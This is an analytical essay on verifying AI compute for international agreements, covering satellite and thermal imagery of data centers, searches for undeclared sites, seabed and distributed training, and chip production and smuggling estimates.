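The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how much ordinary satellite photographs can add to what companies announce. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database, listed the features that an analyst can recognize in images with 50-centimeter pixels, such as substations, generators and cooling towers. Recognizing the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires pixels smaller than 30 centimeters. The author then looked at one site under construction and one in operation. With only two sites, both well documented, the study can show what is possible with images but can't provide an error rate.

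The site under construction was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 15 October 2024 the data center company Khazna announced that it had broken ground there on a 100 MW facility. The European satellite Sentinel-2, whose images are free and have ten-meter pixels, had passed over the day before. Its image shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth inside it, so the announcement was accurate.

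Khazna's next claim held up less well. On 21 April 2025 it said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that the steel could not have been finished. That image alone leaves a little room for doubt because it was taken 18 days before the press release, but later images remove nearly all of it. They show the foundation still gaining layers in late May and June, and the metal frame only nearing completion in August. The study allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

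Khazna also changed its schedule. In October 2024 it said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to complete an "initial project phase" in December 2026.

The operating site was Colossus, the data center of the AI company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee, which has room for about 200,000 AI chips. Three substations stand next to it. The local utility had published the capacities of two, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third looked about as large as the 150 MW one, so the author inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. This fits the utility's announcement in May 2025 that xAI had 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW. However, the announcement came before the study, so the match is a weak test of the estimate.

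For this site, the cooling equipment was a much less precise source than the utility. Estimates with Epoch AI's method ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. That range includes the published 300 MW, but it is too wide to distinguish a site that obeys a 250 MW limit from one that uses nearly twice that much.

xAI had also installed natural gas turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI was offered permits in 2024 for 15 temporary ones, but photographs from a specially commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

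This is probably the clearest success for overhead images at any AI site. The images were taken from an airplane, but the study argues that a satellite could have done the same job. They worked because the permits limited the number of turbines, which are large and stand outdoors. A photograph would have been much less useful if the permits had limited the turbines' running hours. It would be even less useful for checking a limit on FLOP, which is further removed from anything a camera can count.

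### Late buildings and cold roofs

Investors want this kind of evidence for their own reasons, and they got a lot of it during 2026. In the simplest cases, a company claimed progress at a site that had no building. Fermi America raised $746 million on the stock market in October 2025 to build what it called the world's largest data center, near Amarillo, Texas. The company said on its website that the initial phase of construction was complete. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) compared satellite images up to April and found that Fermi had not started its first buildings. Fermi could reply that the initial phase meant preparing the land, much as Khazna could redefine its steel structures. That reply might not reassure investors who had expected a million square feet of finished space by April.

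Forecasting a delay is harder than seeing that a site is still empty. In April the Financial Times used data from SynMax, a company that sells satellite-based tracking of energy and construction projects, to report that about 40% of US data centers due in 2026 were likely to be more than three months late. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* describes recording the dates when land clearing starts and the first structure goes up, then predicting completion from how long earlier projects took. One building was due to open on 30 June 2026, but its first structures had appeared only in March, and SynMax's median estimate was April 2027. SynMax expected another building to open more than seven months early.

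A ten-building, 1.4 GW campus is under construction for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, with delivery due in the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026), relaying a Financial Times investigation, reports that satellite images from early April showed six cleared plots, with signs of construction on only one. The analytics group, SynMax, thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but that 2027 was more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle disputed the reports and said they were on schedule.

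Both sides could be right if they mean different schedules, since a company can deliver its first building on time and still be more than two years away from the full 1.4 GW. In July, Epoch AI estimated that the tenth building would be operational in November 2028, using completion dates from Texas state filings and adding six months for installing and testing equipment. If the announcement meant that the whole campus would be running in 2026, the images rule that out.

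Industry-wide figures are less reliable than findings about one site because they depend on which projects are counted. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that a statistic from the research firm Sightline Climate relied on a sample with too many speculative projects that were never likely to open in 2026. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing forecast, but their objection is a good one, and SynMax's 40% figure is worth checking for the same problem.

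A finished building may also be idle. On 9 March 2026 SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, that a developer was building for the cloud company Nebius. Industry reports listed the first building, with 50 MW, as operational since October 2025. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that the cooling units were on the roof but uniformly cold, so the building was not yet running. The second building, due to start up in February, was still a steel frame.

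Knuhtsen and colleagues reached different conclusions about the same building. From the chillers visible in satellite images, they inferred that the developer had delivered the first 25 MW around October, that roughly 25 MW had power in mid-December, and that the full 50 MW was complete in January or February. They agree with SynMax that the project was late, since the developer's original target for 50 MW was September 2025. But if 25 MW of servers had been running on 9 March, the building would have had to release the heat they produced.

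The thermal images seem like better evidence on this point, because an installed chiller may be switched off. But they come from a single flight, so they can't rule out a shutdown that day. The servers may also have arrived long after the chillers. SynMax sells its drone flights and SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, so neither is disinterested.

Thermal cameras also work from orbit. SatVu, which sells such images, has published one of an American data center in which active chillers and transformers stand out from dormant ones. Its newer satellite, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is too coarse to count small fans but probably good enough to tell whether a large building is giving off heat. A government could also use satellite images to look at a site where it couldn't fly a drone.

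### Huawei's site at Horinger

China is a more realistic test for a treaty, since permits there are harder to find and a foreign analyst can't fly a drone over the site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry updated on 6 November 2026, lists a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s.

Huawei began clearing the land in October 2023. The researchers looked for small signs of activity in the images to decide when each building started operating. A satellite camera often records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan can leave colored smears that a stationary one doesn't.

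| Image date | What the researchers saw | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, with fans turning | 42 MW |
| March 2026 | Water vapor above Building 1; a crane over Building 4 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 complete, with fans turning and cars outside | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 complete, with fans turning | 170 MW |

This is good evidence that the buildings were in use by those dates, but weaker evidence of how heavily they were used, because a few turning fans don't show that every rack is full. To estimate occupancy, Epoch AI applies to each building a reported figure that about 76% of racks in the wider Horinger area are occupied. If the AI buildings were 95% full, the same calculation would give over 210 MW.

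The type of chip is also partly a guess. The researchers assume a mix of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, which needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 for a real H100. If the buildings held H100s instead, 170 MW would power about 130,000 of them, so a wrong guess about the chip could be as serious as a large error in counting the fans.

Even so, the entry puts useful limits on what Huawei could have done there. With 81,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about five weeks if every chip worked on it. With the 19,000 the site had in summer 2025, it would have taken five months. A claim that Huawei did a run that size at Horinger in 2024 would be very hard to believe, because the first building wasn't running until 2025.

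Epoch AI also projects 216 MW by late December 2026 and 351 MW in early 2028. It based the December projection on a local government notice about the completion of another building, adding three months to install the servers. Satellite images can't confirm either projection yet.

### What the images leave out

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from images. The Federation of American Scientists reports this objection and accepts that the images can't show chips, but says analysts can still use them to check construction and visible equipment independently of the owner, and to make broad estimates of capacity. It adds that images of a half-built hall may show how many rows of racks the owner plans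 to install.

Both positions hold up fairly well. The objection now looks too pessimistic about power, since an estimate within a factor of 1.4 can distinguish a 20 MW site from a 200 MW one. But cooling equipment indicates how much power a site could use, and the site may use far less on a given day. The objection holds for chip type and mostly holds for the number of chips, which depends on the type. Analysts need other records to establish the type and number.

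Satellite images are more useful for refuting claims of scale than for confirming them. If all of a site's cooling is visible and has a capacity of 50 MW, the site can't run 200 MW of chips for long. But the owner of a site with 200 MW of cooling may have filled only a quarter of the racks.

Satellite images can also rule out some claims about timing, but they can't show the day a run began. If an image shows that a site had no roof in January, no run took place there that month. High-resolution images are sporadic, so a 29-day run could start and finish between two of them. Epoch AI warns that by the time one shows a campus passing 1 GW, the real figure might already be 1.2 or 1.5 GW.

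Analysts can learn very little from satellite images about what a data center is used for. They can sometimes distinguish AI computing from ordinary computing, because AI chips need much more cooling. At Horinger, for example, Epoch AI found cooling on that scale in the west and south of the campus but not in the north. But analysts can't tell from the images whether the chips are used for training or inference.

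An analyst who measures a data center's power accurately may still not know which company is using it. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from Oracle, Amazon and others, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for any particular data center is often secret.

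## Searching for undeclared data centers

Analysts knew where Huawei's Horinger campus was before they sized it, but someone searching for an undeclared data center has to consider every building in the country that could hold one. The owner of a secret site would also try to avoid creating the news reports and local records that Epoch AI starts from. Misjudging the cooling at a known site might put the estimate off by a factor of 1.4, but mistaking a hidden data center for a cold-storage warehouse leaves all of its chips out of the count. Ordinary buildings also vastly outnumber hidden data centers, so even a very low false alarm rate would send inspectors to many warehouses.

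### What gives a site away

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data center has to be before a search would miss it. The paper first considers sites that nobody is trying to hide, for which this size depends mostly on cooling.

By one estimate, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW. It sheds the heat through tall cooling towers on the ground or large water-cooled chillers, and such towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. Cooling towers alone don't identify a data center, because 3% of a million small buildings is still 30,000. But some of those buildings have smaller rooftop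 units, which an analyst could distinguish from tall towers on the ground.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Data centers worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those of a hospital or supermarket | Somewhere between the other two counts |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few small air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

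The counts come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought their figure for sites above 10 MW was probably too low. The counts also cover only data centers, and other buildings can look the same on an electricity bill. An analyst with a utility's records would search for a high load that barely falls at night. Smelters, paper mills, cold storage warehouses and telephone exchanges all have loads like that. So do cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of them in the country, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. A 0.1 MW site is one of millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States.

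Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most unconcealed sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly from satellite images, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They don't separately describe the visible signs of a site with 100,000, presumably because it would have more of the same kinds of equipment.

Whether a 10 MW threshold is good enough depends on the limit the verifier wants to enforce. Four of the compared treaty proposals cap training compute at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only three days to reach 10²⁴. Even 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in 29 days, in a building with the same chillers as a supermarket. Satellite searches might therefore help a lot in enforcing a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP but be nearly useless for a cap of 10²⁴.

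The threshold also depends on heat, so the amount of computing a search could miss will grow as chips become more efficient. Better algorithms also reduce the amount a violator needs.

### The test behind the 10 MW threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single analysis. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies sites as data centers or not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

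The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results can't show whether the program starts to fail at, say, 4 MW or 9 MW. Four misses also don't show that the program can't find small sites, since a program that finds half of them would miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites were above 10 MW, so the perfect score in that range could be strong or weak evidence. At the 95% confidence level, a perfect score on 20 sites would be compatible with a true miss rate as high as 14%, and one on 100 sites with a rate of up to about 3%.

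They don't report the false alarm rate either, which matters even more for a search. Analysts could dismiss many false alarms after a closer look, but they might also dismiss a real data center.

The test also used only sites whose power capacity was already known. It is decent evidence that software can recognize large, undisguised data centers, but not that a state would find a disguised one. The test could also underestimate what states can detect, because intelligence agencies may have better methods and images than a public project.

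MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives a similar number. It says that sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate sites down to around 10,000. This is a judgment rather than a second test, so it adds only a little support. For smaller sites, the draft relies on domestic authorities working with the treaty's inspectors. That could work well against a company hiding chips from its own government, which can demand electricity records and enter buildings, but it would work badly if the government itself was hiding them. The think tank IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally, which would at least not depend on the suspected government's help.

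### Uncataloged sites are mostly not hidden

In November 2025, Epoch AI's database of large data centers covered about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered. Epoch AI's researchers had looked only for sites large and visible enough to check through public sources, not for every building with AI chips, so the other 85% was not necessarily hidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten apply the 15% to a world total of 20.2 million AI chips, which gives about 3 million chips in cataloged sites. Separate Epoch AI records link 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. At least 12.7 million chips outside the database therefore have a known owner, and most are presumably in commercial data centers that nobody has tried to conceal. A verifier would still have to find the buildings, but could begin by asking the owners. The chips with no known owner are a bigger problem, though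 some may belong to smaller companies.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast about a proposed US-China agreement, put the share of AI-relevant computing in large data centers that their owners could declare at about 99%. This is compatible with the 15%, because the 99% includes large sites that Epoch AI hasn't cataloged. But if 1% of the 20.2 million chips were elsewhere, that would be about 200,000 chips, enough for two very large training clusters.

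### When the owner hides the site

Deliberate concealment makes all of these figures worse. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They give no probability and describe concealment as under-investigated.

An owner might disguise the building, put it underground or generate its own electricity. Combining images with electricity records helps to some extent, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. Koopmanschap and Barten call the two methods independent, which is reasonable for a site that happens to look like a warehouse. It is less reasonable when the owner is trying to evade both methods, because that effort could cause both to fail.

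The other technical methods have narrower uses:

- Drones and aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, and from the side as well as from above, but a state can close its airspace.
- Intercepted network traffic reveals little, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data inside the building.
- Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up vibration from cooling equipment, even underground. They have to be near the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

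It may be easier to detect a covert AI project than to find its data center. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking spending, since such a project would have to buy chips, other components and perhaps the raw materials to make them. They also suggest checking what the hundreds to thousands of people with the necessary skills are working on. Both methods could reveal that a secret project exists without showing where it is. They also become less effective for smaller sites, because a smaller project would spend less and employ fewer experts.

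The search would be easier if states also tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the verifier would then need to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. A cheater could still have a hidden data center, but couldn't easily add to it or replace its aging chips.

### Data centers on the seabed

A data center on the seabed has no visible roof, and the sea cools it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly carry out a training run there with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

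Powering and cooling the undersea cluster seem feasible. It would need 150 to 200 MW, which existing types of submarine cable can carry, and 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each. But this is far beyond anything that companies have built. A pod that Microsoft kept on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 drew 240 kW and held none of the graphics processors used to train large models.

Repairs are the main obstacle to training a large model in sealed pods. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Not all of these failures need a technician, but technicians often have to clean or reconnect network links by hand, which they can't do inside a sealed pod. A state could install a lot of spare equipment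 instead, but this would be expensive and cause a long delay.

Once the cluster was running, it could be very hard to find. Teague and colleagues estimate how much it would warm the water:

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

In nearly still water, 150 MW of heat would warm the surface by roughly 0.7 to 2.4°C. Most coastal currents are much faster and would keep the warming below the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C, so infrared satellite images would show nothing unusual. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of a data center's transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away. Getting that close would usually mean placing the microphones inside the suspect state's territorial waters, where ships, pumping stations and wind farms hum at the same frequency.

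Construction would be much easier to notice. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that such a cluster needs. Cable ships carry transponders that broadcast their positions, and satellites can spot ships that switch their transponders off. Satellites can also watch the few shipyards able to make large pressure vessels. A state that laid its cables before an agreement took effect might avoid suspicion, but repair ships would probably have to keep coming back.

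Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building. This seems right, since technicians can walk into either. However, the study doesn't analyze sites on land in the same detail.

### Many small sites

A violator might also avoid building a large site by spreading the training run across small ones. Chips in an ordinary training run constantly exchange results over very fast connections, so companies put them in the same building. In distributed training, each small site, or node, trains a copy of the model on different data, and the nodes combine their results from time to time.

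Distributed training already works at a modest scale. Clark (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained this way. He also describes a later version of the method that sends parts of the model in turn, which lowers the peak demand on the connection, and lets the nodes keep training during the transfers. But Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, so INTELLECT-1 doesn't show that a distributed run could produce a frontier model.

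MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It would also forbid linking unregistered clusters for a joint training run, but an owner caught with one small node could deny that it was part of a larger run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulator built to examine this problem. The simulator uses results from published experiments to predict how well distributed training would work at untested scales.

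MIRI then changed the draft to also require owners to register clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and force the violator to use five times as many nodes.

MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network would stay secret. Most existing chips would already be on the register. The network would need tens of thousands of nodes, each visited by technicians, any of whom might report it. Inspectors who found one node might also be able to trace its connections to the others.

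This argument is good for a frontier-scale network but weaker for smaller runs, and it would not help a searcher spot a node from outside. A node with 16 H100s draws about 20 kilowatts, a fifth of what the smallest site that Koopmanschap and Barten consider uses, and even that site has no distinctive outward sign. MIRI's case therefore depends on chip records and people.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the run. The draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s, or 63 nodes, could reach in 29 days at 40% utilization. Even if slow connections and the memory rule raised the number of nodes tenfold, to 630, a few dozen trusted technicians might be able to run them. Chip records wouldn't necessarily help, since a register covering 99% of today's 20.2 million chips would miss about 200,000.

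The resulting model would be much less valuable than a frontier model, so a state might not think training it is worth the risk, but doing so would still break the treaty. MIRI's simulator can't determine how well future methods will work, and any method that needs less communication would make distributed training easier.

### How long a secret project could last

A search that succeeds eventually may still be too slow. Suppose that it has the same chance of finding a hidden project every month:

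chance of staying hidden for n months = (1 − monthly chance of detection)ⁿ

| Monthly chance of detection | Time until discovery is as likely as not | Chance that a one-month run finishes undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 months | 98% |
| 5% | 14 months | 95% |
| 10% | 7 months | 90% |

If a secret project has a 10% chance of being found each month, one that needs two years has only an 8% chance of staying hidden, but a one-month run would still usually finish. Searching is therefore better at stopping a long program of secret research than a single run on chips that are already in place.

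The chance of discovering an undeclared data center project would probably be highest during construction, and it would rise with the number of sites. If a project had 150 sites and each had an independent 0.1% chance of discovery per month, the chance of finding at least one would be about 14% a month. These numbers are made up, and there seems to be little published work that estimates the real ones.

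The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a related model as part of *Plan A*, its scenario for a US-China agreement on AI. China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant computing (80% confidence interval) by the start of the deal without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation", according to the main estimate as quoted in a comment on *Plan A*. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and cheats competently, and that the United States competently carries out its side of the plan.

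The median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is large because the world is expected to have far more chips by the time of the scenario. If 1.5 million is at most 1.4% of the total, the total must be at least 107 million H100-equivalents. The same range of percentages applied to today's 20.2 million chips would give roughly 20,000 to 280,000.

These figures measure the amount of computing hidden at the start, not how long it would stay hidden. The United States might also have strong suspicions long before it had evidence that met the standard of being unambiguous.

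Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario it introduces, estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If this is right, inspectors could take several years to find the project and still reach it before it became dangerous.

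But the decade depends on several uncertain assumptions. In the scenario, the permitted projects get much more computing power while the rules slow progress in algorithms, which a secret project could copy. The decade also depends on the secret project being unable to steal the parameters of more advanced models, and on an estimate that having a tenth of the computing power would make an AI-driven acceleration of AI research six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The AI Futures Project says its team had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

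AI could also make leaks less likely. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a blog post that its author says may not meet readers' standards for rigor, argues that a company could replace many of its researchers with AI systems that it could monitor completely and whose memories it could erase. The author accepts that computing and energy on this scale are hard to hide. But a company might not need to hide them, because data centers that serve customers look very similar to those that run secret research. In that case, even a perfect search for undeclared data centers would miss the research.

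## Counting chips through sales, customs and court records

A verifier who can't find a hidden data center can still work out how many chips could be in one. The method is called material accounting:

chips that could be hidden ≤ chips produced − chips in known hands

If factories have made 20 million chips and the verifier knows where 19 million of them are, hidden sites can hold at most one million in total. Calculating this limit requires good figures for production and for who holds the chips, but no satellite images.

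AI chip production can be counted because very few companies can make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step for AI chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. Inspectors at a handful of sites could therefore count nearly every new chip.

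No inspectors have that access yet, so public estimates start from revenue. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's reported AI computing revenue among chip models, then divides each share by that model's estimated price. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, provided a check on this method when he disclosed sales through October 2025. Outside China, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million of the newer Blackwells. Epoch AI's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million.

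That is fairly close for such an indirect method, although the researchers had adjusted their Hopper prices partly to fit the disclosure. But a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the 460,000 missing Blackwells come to over a million H100-equivalents. Other makers' chips are harder to count. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million to account for figures Amazon had disclosed.

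### The 4.5 million left over

The 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten call chips are actually H100-equivalents, the unit in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. They divide roughly as follows at the end of 2025:

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese companies, taken together | 1.12 |
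| Everyone else | 3.36 |

The first three rows make up the 15.7 million that Koopmanschap and Barten describe as traced to an owning company. "Traced" is too strong a word, because nobody followed individual chips. Epoch AI mostly divided Nvidia's sales among its big customers, using Nvidia's statements that large cloud companies provide about half of its data center revenue, analysts' estimates of each company's share, and the companies' capital spending.

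The other 4.5 million is an upper bound on hidden capacity, probably a very loose one, and the amount that somebody is deliberately hiding could be close to zero. Epoch AI attributes the Chinese chips to a country without naming the companies. The last row includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects in countries such as Canada and France, and Tesla, which has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the 4.5 million. Some of those chips may not be running. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, assuming that installation takes three months.

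The bound can also be too low. It leaves out any chips missing from the production figures, such as roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese makers other than Huawei. An error in the big companies' share of the world total matters more, since a share five percentage points lower would add a million to the remainder. If the total itself were 10% too low, the remainder would rise by only about 450,000, because most owners' holdings are calculated as shares of sales and so would rise too.

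A known owner can also have a secret site, which is a more serious problem. Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), so a hidden cluster of 100,000 would use 2% of its chips without changing its ownership total. Ownership figures put an upper bound on how many chips an unknown buyer could have, but to bound how many Google could be hiding, someone would have to count the chips at its declared sites.

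### Smuggled chips

Smugglers evading the US ban on exporting Nvidia's best chips to China must make chips disappear from the records, as would a state cheating on a chip treaty. The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is a small example of material accounting. Press reports say that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have an innocent explanation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) therefore allows for anything from zero to 50,000 chips reaching China.

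The report estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's computing capacity and 3% of the world's. Most of these chips seem to have passed through server makers or smaller Asian cloud companies, so they should be included in the 3.36 million in the table's last row.

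Epoch AI estimated the flow in two ways. One starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains, using allegations from indictments and press investigations that cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed and a case involving the server maker Supermicro account for nearly 90% of that total. Prosecutors allege that people at Supermicro sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent most of them to China, but the indictment quantifies only $510 million of shipments that arrived.

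The researchers reduce the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scale it up to include undetected smuggling. To do this, they divide by the share of smuggling that has been detected, using a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80% (a note gives 60% as the upper end). If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%.

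That one guess accounts for most of the uncertainty, and the researchers based it largely on estimates for other crimes, which suggest that 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. A case from October 2026 suggests that they were at least right to assume some smuggling had gone undetected. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer, whom prosecutors accuse of helping to send China over $300 million of servers, mostly in 2023 and 2024. The company isn't on Epoch AI's April list, although some of the same servers could be listed under a broker's name.

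The other estimate starts with chips on sale inside China. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The total is imprecise because the range for each seller's volume is so wide.

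| Estimate | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined range is narrower because the researchers averaged random draws from the two estimates. That method assumes the errors in the two estimates are independent, but some of the same evidence may affect both. For example, the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were on sale in China during about three months of 2025, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of them came from the alleged Supermicro scheme. The range should probably be somewhat wider.

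### The people behind the numbers

These estimates depend heavily on what people told reporters and investigators, even though they look technical. Two of the cases come from brokers who called themselves William and Mike and described orders of 2,400 and 4,800 chips. The Wall Street Journal had contact with 25 sellers and the New York Times spoke to 11. Reporters also saw contracts and photographs, but a seller may exaggerate his stock to attract customers or understate it to avoid attention. One of the smaller cases relies on a plea deal.

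An analyst who uses the 660,000 figure to back up an informant should therefore check whether the informant, or someone he heard the story from, was also a source for the figure.

Customs records depend less on informants, but they show very little of the trade. The nonprofit C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, according to Diario TI. That is about half a percent of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that C4ADS counted only chips that the records mention explicitly, so a smuggler could avoid the count by declaring them as something else. Some valuable shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, which is suspicious but doesn't show what was in the boxes.

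Physical checks can fail too. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants showed auditors replica servers and moved identification labels to hide where the real ones had gone. An auditor who only counted servers and read their labels would have found nothing wrong.

A newer and much higher estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which said in November 2026 that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, without giving a number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, using each chip's own rated power. That would be about 3.75 million H100-equivalents, more than the "everyone else" row at the end of 2025. If the 1.5 GW includes the rest of the server, as IT power does, the total would be about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The second reading seems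 more plausible, unless a great many of the chips arrived in 2026.

In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, Fernholz writes that Epoch AI estimates about two million chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The median estimate in Epoch AI's April report was 466,000 physical chips, and it is unclear whether the larger number is a revision or a mistake.

### How many chips China has

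ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every way in which Chinese companies get computing capacity:

| Source | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
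| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Smuggling and rental account for about half of the total and most of the uncertainty. News can also change the smuggling estimate. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public.

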